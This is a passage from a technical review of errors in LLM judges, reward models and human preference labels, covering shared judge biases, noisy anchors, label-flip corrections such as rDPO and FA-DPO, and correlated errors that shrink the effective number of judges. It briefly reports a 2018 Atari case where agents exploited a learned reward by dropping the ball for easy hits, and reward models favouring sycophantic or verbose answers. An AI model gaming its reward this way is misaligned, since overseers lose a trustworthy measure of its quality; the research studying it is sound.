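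The 60% is hard to interpret without the human figures. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to even but well above the 20.9% for people. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, so the high rate alone doesn't show a bias.

Miscalibration also includes some noise, because people often disagreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness. Reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs. The gap between the overall rates is better evidence of bias, because label errors in opposite directions can cancel out in those rates.

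A rewrite meant to change one feature sometimes changes others too. The paper's example of a longer answer adds the advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, so a judge might prefer it for the extra information rather than its length. Another weakness, in the vagueness results, is that the three labellers were study authors who knew what was being tested.

Once researchers have found a bias, they can use the same kind of rewriting to train against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had the exaggerated feature. The average gap between the models' preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Only the reductions in miscalibration for jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance. The method also works only for features that someone thinks to test.

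### Why judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose researchers repeat each judgement until the noise averages out. Judge j's score for answer a is then

scoreⱼ(a) = T(a) + bⱼ(a)

where T(a) is the answer's true quality and bⱼ(a) is the judge's bias on that answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot separate true quality from an error that all the judges share. The proof is short:

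1. Choose any function h(a) that gives each answer a number, for example a positive one for short answers and a negative one for long answers. The paper requires these numbers to average zero over the possible answers to a question.
2. Add h(a) to the true quality, and subtract it from every judge's bias.
3. Add the two parts together. The h(a) cancels, because (T(a) + h(a)) + (bⱼ(a) − h(a)) = T(a) + bⱼ(a), so every judge's score is the same as before.

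In the following example, h is 1 for the short answer and −1 for the long one.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1's score | 6 | 8 |
| Judge 2's score | 5 | 9 |
| True quality, if judge 1 is unbiased | 6 | 8 |
| True quality, if both judges overrate length | 7 | 7 |

Either pair of true values could have produced these scores. In one case the long answer is better by two points, and in the other the answers are equally good. Any statistic computed only from the scores, such as an average or a correlation, is the same in both cases. More judges or more repeats would not help, because h cancels in every score.

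Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding a shared error requires either an outside anchor or an assumption about the structure of the errors. *CARE* (2026), for example, assumes that hidden factors such as verbosity or formality affect all the judges' scores, and it models those factors. Its corrections can be trusted only to the extent that this assumption holds.

Many researchers treat disagreement between judges as a warning of error, but it misses what the judges share. Split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges have in common and a part u that is the judge's own. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's average. The average contains c as well, so c drops out. For M judges whose own parts are independent and equally variable,

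expected disagreement = (M − 1)/M × variance of u

error variance of the panel's average = variance of c + (variance of u)/M

The variances here are across answers, so a bonus for long answers counts towards them. Two panels of four judges show how misleading disagreement can be:

| Panel | Variance of c | Variance of u | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
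| Only separate errors | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The panel with separate errors disagrees ten times as much, but its average has less than half the error variance.

*CulturalRiddles* (2026) compared two LLM judges with native speakers on answers to riddles from many cultures. The judges agreed with the speakers about as well as the speakers agreed with each other, but the two judges had about two-thirds of their errors in common. They both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Each judge rejected 25 to 29% of the valid answers that differed from the expected one.

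Using judges from several companies may not remove the bias they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found correlated errors among ten judges, and even stronger correlations among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. The paper recommends estimating shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. Without such a check, a larger panel may only measure the judges' common taste more precisely. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports this effect for Indian languages, where combining judges moved the result towards their shared preference.

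### Noisy anchors and the two-anchor method

An anchor usually has errors too. Suppose its value is T + η, where T is the true score and η is a random error, and the panel's average score has an error E. Subtracting the anchor from the panel's average gives an apparent error of E − η. The researcher subtracts the same anchor from every judge's score, so −η enters every judge's apparent error and looks exactly like an error the judges share.

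Squaring the apparent error gives

(E − η)² = E² − 2Eη + η²

If the anchor's error η averages to zero and is independent of E, the middle term averages to zero. That leaves the average of E² plus the variance of η, so the judges look worse than they are.

With two anchors, the researcher multiplies the two apparent errors instead of squaring one:

(E − η₁)(E − η₂) = E² − Eη₁ − Eη₂ + η₁η₂

If the anchors' errors average to zero and are independent of each other and of E, the last three terms average to zero and only E² is left. Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation with four judges and a true error variance of 0.625:

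| Anchor's error variance | Estimate with one anchor | Estimate with two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The simulation made the anchors independent by design, which is hard to achieve with real ones. If two anchors share an error, that error stays in the product and looks like the judges' error. If even one anchor shares the judges' bias, the subtraction removes that bias from the judges' apparent error, and the judges look better than they are.

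Afrin and Shihab have verified the method only on synthetic data. They also compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means that at least one model measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts. They recommend combining anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge model.

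*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) tries to measure how much an anchor shares the judges' errors. It assumes that a single common factor explains the overlap. The paper acknowledges that this assumption can't be tested, but adds checks for the violations that would matter most.

### When people can be the anchor

For some tasks, an anchor need not depend on anyone's taste, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. Another option is to create the error on purpose. *Tampered ML* (2026) planted flaws in machine-learning research designs and asked models to choose between each flawed design and the original. The models often chose correctly when the two designs appeared in one order but not the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92.0% of the time, according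 to another model that checked it, so position bias had changed its verdict on problems it could solve.

For open-ended answers, people are often the only practical anchor, and whether their leanings count as errors depends on what the judge is meant to measure. If it is meant to predict what users prefer, a representative group of users can serve as the anchor, and their preference for long answers is part of what the judge should predict. If it is meant to measure how accurate or useful an answer is, the same preference is an error, and a judge trained on human preferences may well have it too. If people overrate long answers by 0.3 points and the judge overrates them by 0.5, comparing the two shows only 0.2 points of the judge's 0.5-point bias.

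Comparing reward models with people can miss a bias they share, as may have happened with list formatting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was a list. The reward models and the people in the study preferred lists about equally, so the comparison showed little bias. If lists do not help readers, both groups were wrong in the same way.

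People make better anchors when they know something that the judges do not, as native speakers do with riddles from their own culture. It is also better to have them check a random sample of all cases than only those where a model and the original annotators disagree, because the disagreements exclude errors that both share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 such disagreements. Many of the apparent model errors were annotators' mistakes, and in a few cases both were wrong. The study notes that annotators may also have been wrong where the models agreed with them. Asking people to label the same answers again shows how noisy their labels are, but not which biases they share with the judges.

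| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same call | A judge's noise | All bias |
| Swap the order of two answers | Position bias | Leanings that are the same in both orders, such as a taste for length |
| Rewrite an answer to change one feature | A leaning towards that feature | Features that nobody tests, and whether the leaning is an error |
| Compare judges with each other | Errors that differ between judges | Errors that all the judges share |
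| Compare judges with one outside anchor | Shared errors, mixed with the anchor's noise | Errors that the anchor shares with the judges |
| Compare judges with two independent anchors | The size of the judges' error without the anchors' noise | Errors that either anchor shares with the judges |

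## Human preference labels: slips, missing opinions, real disagreement and shared leanings

People's labels train reward models and often serve as the anchor for checking judges. A label can be a poor guide to which answer is better for four different reasons:

- A slip is a label the person did not intend, for example because of a wrong click or a misread answer.
- An answer without an opinion comes from someone who has no view but has to choose.
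- A real disagreement arises when people want different things from an answer. It is an error only if one ranking is right for everyone.
- A shared leaning is a pull that most labellers feel towards the same feature, such as a confident tone, whether or not it improves the answer.

Three checks help to tell them apart.

| | Asking the same person again | Adding more labellers | Rewording the question |
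|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The person usually gives the intended answer | The majority outvotes it | Little changes, unless clearer instructions prevent slips |
| No opinion | The answer often changes | The split stays near even, or follows whatever the question suggests | The result can move a lot |
| Real disagreement | The answer stays the same | The split remains, and its size becomes clearer | The split remains, unless people had understood the question differently |
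| Shared leaning | The answer stays the same | The majority looks more certain | The leaning usually remains |

An even split could come from people with no opinion or from two groups with firm ones, and asking the same people again shows which. A shared leaning is harder to find because labellers agree with themselves and with each other, so their labels look correct. Detecting it requires comparing the labels with an outside reference or rewriting the answers in a controlled way.

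A labeler with no opinion may pick the answer on the left. This habit, like a judge's position bias, counts as noise only if the order of the answers is random.

### How often labellers agree

Recent agreement rates vary widely with the task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so researchers often report kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance:

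(0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.43

Kappa was higher for law (0.50) than for the arts (0.35). *TaP* (2025) found agreement close to 80% on pairs of chatbot answers. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that people agreed only 56.0% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive.

People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they knew what they had wanted. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The standard error is at least 5 points, and a change to "about the same" counted as a different choice. Even so, a single label is clearly a noisy measurement of a person's own preference.

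A repeat rate does not show whether people slipped or had no opinion. Suppose they always pick a side. A rate of 68% could mean that they have a view on every pair but choose the wrong answer 20% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It could also mean that they have a firm view on 36% of pairs and flip a coin for the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Asking a third time would not help, because people would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs under either explanation. Asking a fourth time would start to distinguish the two explanations, because slips would produce a two–two split on 15% of pairs and coin flips would produce one on 24%.

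Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had called "much better" but only 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better", perhaps because some slight preferences were barely opinions. With so few comparisons, though, the difference could be due to chance.

Researchers sometimes treat human agreement as a ceiling for models. The study of research reports calls its 71.4% agreement between experts a practical upper bound for any model trained on those labels. That bound is too low if the disagreement comes from independent slips. Experts who each pick the better report 83% of the time would agree with each other 71.4% of the time, but a model that always picked the better report would agree with a given expert 83% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an LLM judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while individuals agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time, partly because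 a majority vote is less noisy than one person's label.

### Answers without an opinion

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels do not record a stable preference. It builds on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times correlated only weakly. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

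Ghafouri and colleagues looked in two datasets for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

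These rates depend heavily on the choice of pairs. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for 43,933 PRISM pairs matched by similarity. If the prompts in those pairs were alike but the answers differed, different scores could be reasonable. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and four differed in ways that should have affected the rating.

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave inconsistent scores to exactly the same prompt and answer. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one labeller scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on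 one occasion and evasive on the other. In four cases, the labeller seemed confused about the task. The classification relies on the researchers' reading of the content. The 44 cases also include only those with a large gap between scores, so they cannot show how often people are inconsistent on repeated items.

Rewording a prompt also changed its ratings. For three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that a researcher judged equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. A gap that large is hard to explain as a considered opinion about harm, but it could be a slip.

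### Does removing inconsistent labellers remove a bias?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the labellers also gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency rather than being symmetric noise.

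This filter uses a different measure of inconsistency, and it involves no repeated ratings. The researchers sorted prompts into themes of harm, such as privacy. For each labeller and theme, they calculated

variance of the labeller's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the labeller's ratings

and treated a high ratio as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But prompts in the same theme can differ a great deal. Suppose one labeller rates five privacy prompts 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90. Another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, because some ask how to protect one's own data and others how to find a stranger's address. If the two labellers' ratings vary equally across random prompts, the second labeller has the higher ratio and is also more lenient on average. Yet all five ratings may be settled opinions that this person would repeat a month later.

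A shift after filtering is therefore weak evidence of bias. It could occur because people without opinions tend to give low ratings, or because the filter removes people who draw finer distinctions and find fewer prompts harmful. In the second case, filtering changes whose values count without correcting any error. Only a standard independent of these ratings could show whether the raters kept or the raters removed are closer to the truth, if harmfulness has a single true value.

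The number of changed verdicts also needs a baseline. The researchers simulated panels of five labellers and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Seventeen prompts changed verdict when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of labellers instead of from everyone, and 11 changed when panels were drawn only from the less consistent half. The paper does not compare these numbers with the result for a random half of labellers. Small panels are unstable: if 55% of people rate a prompt as harmful, two random panels of five would reach different verdicts 48% of the time. Repeating the simulation should reduce some of this instability, but when people are almost evenly split on a prompt, almost any change in the pool of labellers can change the majority verdict.

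Asking everyone to rate the same prompts again would be a better test. If the less consistent half gave very different ratings the second time, many of them probably had no firm opinion, but if they gave the same lenient ratings, the disagreement would be real. Whether filtering improves reward models is an open question, according to the paper.

### Real disagreement

Datasets that keep each person's label show how much disagreement a majority vote hides. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed two such datasets: MultiPref, with four labels for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five labels for each of about 12,000. Labellers preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

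The researchers read samples of the split pairs and looked for likely causes, of which a pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53, so it is easy to see why people would disagree about which was better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than labellers' mistakes. This is plausible, but nobody asked the labellers again, so some disagreements may come from people with no firm opinion.

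Whether a minority label is an error depends on what the labels are meant to measure. If 60 of 100 users want the short answer and 40 want the long one, all 100 labels are accurate records of what those users want. A reward model that predicts the majority's choice suits a developer who wants to please most users with a single answer, but not a developer who wants an assistant that adapts to each user. When the question has a correct answer, as in arithmetic, either the minority's or the majority's label can be wrong.

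Reward models tend to score one answer well above the other even when people are split over which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict labellers' combined ratings in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when labellers agreed on a winner. When labellers strongly preferred opposite answers, the average gap was still 1.34, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most labellers considered a tie.

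Part of the problem is that developers often record only the majority's choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a small reward gap, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the dataset records only a win for the majority's answer, that pair looks the same as one on which everyone agreed. Training on every label preserves the proportions, but it did not solve the problem in the experiments. A small gap in a single reward is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that everyone finds the answers similar or that two groups strongly disagree.

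Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a range of rewards for each answer. These models were better at recognising split pairs, improving AUROC by 0.16. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

### Leanings that labellers share

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the classic evidence that confident wording misleads labellers. The researchers instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who marked errors in the answers. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

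Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written in the models' usual tone, but the authors found fewer in the cautious ones. Using more crowdworkers would have made this comparison more precise but still wrong. Measuring how well they agreed would have done little to reveal the problem either. In another experiment in the same paper, they agreed fairly well on factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

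The study also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score. This is weaker evidence of a bias, because good answers may justifiably sound more assertive. The researchers knew what they were testing when they made their own checks, so those checks are an imperfect reference point. The direction of the effect is convincing, but the models date from 2023, and its size may differ for current ones.

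Evidence on length is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which labellers tended to choose the longer answer, but in the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen answers were only about three words longer on average. When Bharadwaj and colleagues deliberately exaggerated length and four other features, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated features on average, with a correlation of −0.12. These findings could all hold if longer answers usually contain more information and labellers prefer the information rather than the length itself. The frequent disagreements about length in *Diverging Preferences* also suggest that much of the taste for length varies from person to person.

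Agreement with the user shows a similar contrast. Some work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and training can amplify this preference. In controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic version only about 50% of the time, while LLM judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. But those rewrites added obvious flattery, such as praise for the question. People may discount such flattery and still prefer an answer that supports what they already believe.

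*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that two people chose the version with markdown, such as headings and bullet points, 57% of the time over 30 pairs. The margin of error was about 13 percentage points, so this does not establish that people lean towards markdown. Four of the five LLM judges chose markdown 17 to 40 points more often than the people did, so a judge's bias may not come from its labellers.

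A shared leaning might also come from working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labellers under prolonged stress may come to reward different answers. The effects average out like other noise if labellers' states vary around a stable preference, but collecting more labels won't remove them if stress pushes most labels in the same direction for months. They propose tests for this hypothesis but report no data on labellers.

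### Correcting random flips

A developer who knows how often labels flip can correct for the flips during training without knowing which labels are wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO minimises the loss −log P, where P is the policy's implied probability of the recorded choice.

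Suppose each label flips with probability q, whatever the pair. Let L be the loss for the correct label and L′ the loss for the reversed one. Ordinary training sees L with probability 1 − q and L′ with probability q, so its average loss is (1 − q)L + qL′, when the developer wants L. The corrected method, called rDPO, computes the loss for both the recorded label and its reverse, multiplies the former by v and the latter by w, and subtracts:

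- If the recorded label is correct, the result is vL − wL′.
- If the recorded label is flipped, the result is vL′ − wL.

Weighting these by 1 − q and q gives an average of

[(1 − q)v − qw] L + [qv − (1 − q)w] L′

For this to equal L, the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0, which gives

v = (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) and w = q/(1 − 2q)

With a flip rate of 20%, v is 1.33 and w is 0.33. If L = 0.30 and L′ = 1.35, the corrected loss is −0.05 for a correct label and 1.70 for a flipped one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 1.70 = 0.30, the same as the loss without flips. In ordinary training, the loss would average 0.51.

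The correction removes the flips' effect on the average loss but makes individual losses more variable. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's error that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q), where q is the flip rate. This factor is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for 40% flips would take about 25 times as many labels. Developers rarely know the flip rate, so they suggest trying several values and checking which works best on held-out data.

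### When flips depend on the content

In real data, flipped labels are unlikely to be equally common across all prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that labellers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Assuming a single flip rate then corrects hard pairs too little and easy pairs too much.

The mistake is worse when flips favour a particular feature. Suppose that labellers without any bias would choose the better answer 75% of the time. Because real labellers like length too much, 40% of labels flip when the better answer is the shorter one, and none flip when it is the longer one. If both situations are equally common, the average flip rate is 20%. A correction with q = 0.2 turns a recorded share s into (s − 0.2)/0.6:

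| | Better answer is shorter | Better answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the better answer, without flips | 75% | 75% |
| Recorded share, with flips | 55% | 75% |
| Share after the correction | 58% | 92% |
| Correct reward gap | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Reward gap without the correction | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Reward gap with the correction | 0.34 | 2.40 |

The correction makes the length bias worse, even though the developer has the right average flip rate. It increases the extra reward a better answer gets for being the longer of the two from 0.90 to 2.06.

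Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the single flip rate with an estimate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, calculates the flip probability qₓ for pair x from the lengths of the answers, how improbable the policy finds the text, and how different the policy's implied rewards are. The probability of the recorded label is then

(1 − qₓ)P + qₓ(1 − P)

where P is the probability without flips. Training alternates between improving the policy and improving the estimates of qₓ. A pair with an estimated flip probability of 0.5 has no influence on the policy, and above 0.5 the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label.

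Xu and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, and training a small model, Pythia-1B, on the result. The table shows how often the model then picked the preferred answer in test pairs with unflipped labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
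| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO did worse than ordinary DPO, while FA-DPO did almost as well as with no added flips. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, FA-DPO also beat the best alternative by 12 points. But these flips were unusually easy to learn, because the researchers chose them with a formula that uses the same kinds of features as FA-DPO and flipped every pair above a threshold. Human mistakes are probably less predictable. With no added flips, FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than the best alternative, but its answers won slightly fewer comparisons.

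FA-DPO also cannot correct people's bias toward longer answers. It uses the size of the difference in length but not which answer is longer, so it would assign the same flip probability to both columns of the earlier example. Adding which answer is longer as an input would not be enough because, as with judges' scores, we would still need an outside anchor or an assumption to tell whether people overrate long answers or long answers really are better.

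### Does the type of noise matter?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found that the amount of noise in preference labels mattered much more than its type. Below a noise rate of 30%, another 10 points of noise reduced the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase cost 20 to 30 points. At any given rate, three types of noise did similar harm:

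- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise flips more labels when the two answers are close in quality.
- Gaussian noise adds a separate random error to the score of each answer before comparing them.

None of these types has a direction that a model could learn. Stochastic noise depends on how close the answers are, but it doesn't favour long, confident or flattering ones. Gaussian noise draws the errors for both answers from the same distribution, so neither has an advantage on average. Gao and colleagues use it to imitate the errors of reward models, but real reward models lean towards features such as jargon and vagueness. The result is good evidence that different kinds of directionless noise do similar damage, but it provides little evidence about shared leanings.

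The "systematic shift noise" test in the newer *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) has the same gap. The noise is meant to represent labellers who consistently overstate or understate how much they prefer an answer, but it moves each affected label one step up or down with equal probability, so the shifts cancel on average. A more informative experiment would flip the same share of labels in two datasets, at random in one and always in favour of the longer answer in the other.

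An older study of video games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), suggests what such an experiment might find. Its agents learned from people's comparisons of short clips, and people mislabelled 5 to 10% of the clips. In simulations, similar error rates did little harm in most of the nine games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Consistent leanings caused a different failure. In Pong and Breakout, labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

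## What averaging and ensembling remove, and what they leave

Averaging several judges' scores reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. How much it helps depends on the number of judges and how correlated their errors are.

### The variance of an average of judges

Suppose M judges score the same answers. They are equally good, so each judge's error has the same variance σ² across answers, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors includes M variances of σ². It also includes a covariance for each of the M(M − 1) ways to pick one judge and then another, and these average ρσ². The average error is the sum divided by M, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by M²:

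variance of the average = (Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²) / M² = σ²(1/M + ρ(M − 1)/M)

If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the panel's average is σ²/M. If they are identical (ρ = 1), the variance stays at σ². For correlations between 0 and 1, it falls towards ρσ² as the panel grows, but never below it.

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance:

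effective number of judges = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Nine judges count as nine independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but as only about two if ρ = 0.44, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99.

| Correlation (ρ) | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The formula covers only errors that vary from answer to answer, so it leaves out any constant bias that the judges share.

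### Nine judges with about two votes

The correlation of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tests of 1,000 items each. In RewardBench, the models chose the better of two answers. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item in the last three tests, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct.

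| Test | Effective judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify that judge without knowing the right answers. Using the panel did protect against picking a poor judge. On MNLI, the panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average judge.

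Agreement between the judges was much weaker evidence that an answer was correct than it seemed. All nine agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong on only about 0.02% of the items they agreed on.

Judges' errors can be correlated because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffling each judge's errors within the groups. The average correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty as measured by human disagreement explains little of it. But the items that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models, and on ambiguous items the majority's answer may not be the only reasonable one. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

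Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number of judges on MNLI at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with 15 models. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

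### Models from different companies

Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choices would match 33% of the time. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that had neither in common.

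Later studies measured how often models are wrong on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with two types of simple classifier, called probes. The table shows the correlations from both studies and Kohli's for MNLI, with the effective number of judges each implies for a panel of nine.

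| Test | Same family: correlation | Same family: effective judges | Different families: correlation | Different families: effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's sentence pairs | 0.44 | 2.0 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Chen's mixed questions | 0.53 | 1.7 | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Chen's harder questions | 0.40 | 2.1 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| True or false claims, first probe | 0.36 | 2.3 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| True or false claims, second probe | 0.42 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 2.4 |

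Choosing judges from different families therefore helps, but it adds less than one effective judge in every row. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini.

Gorbett and colleagues also show why a lower correlation may prevent few shared mistakes. If two judges each accept a share p of false claims, the share that both accept is

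p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two judges each have an error rate p of 20% and their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of items. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In the actual data, the share with one probe was 9.8% for judges from the same model family and 8.9% for judges from different families. With the other probe, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%. A more accurate second judge may therefore help more than one from a different company.

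### Does correlation rise with capability?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company, architecture and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. More recent evidence mostly fits this trend. Hossain and colleagues found the strongest correlations among the most accurate frontier judges. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges.

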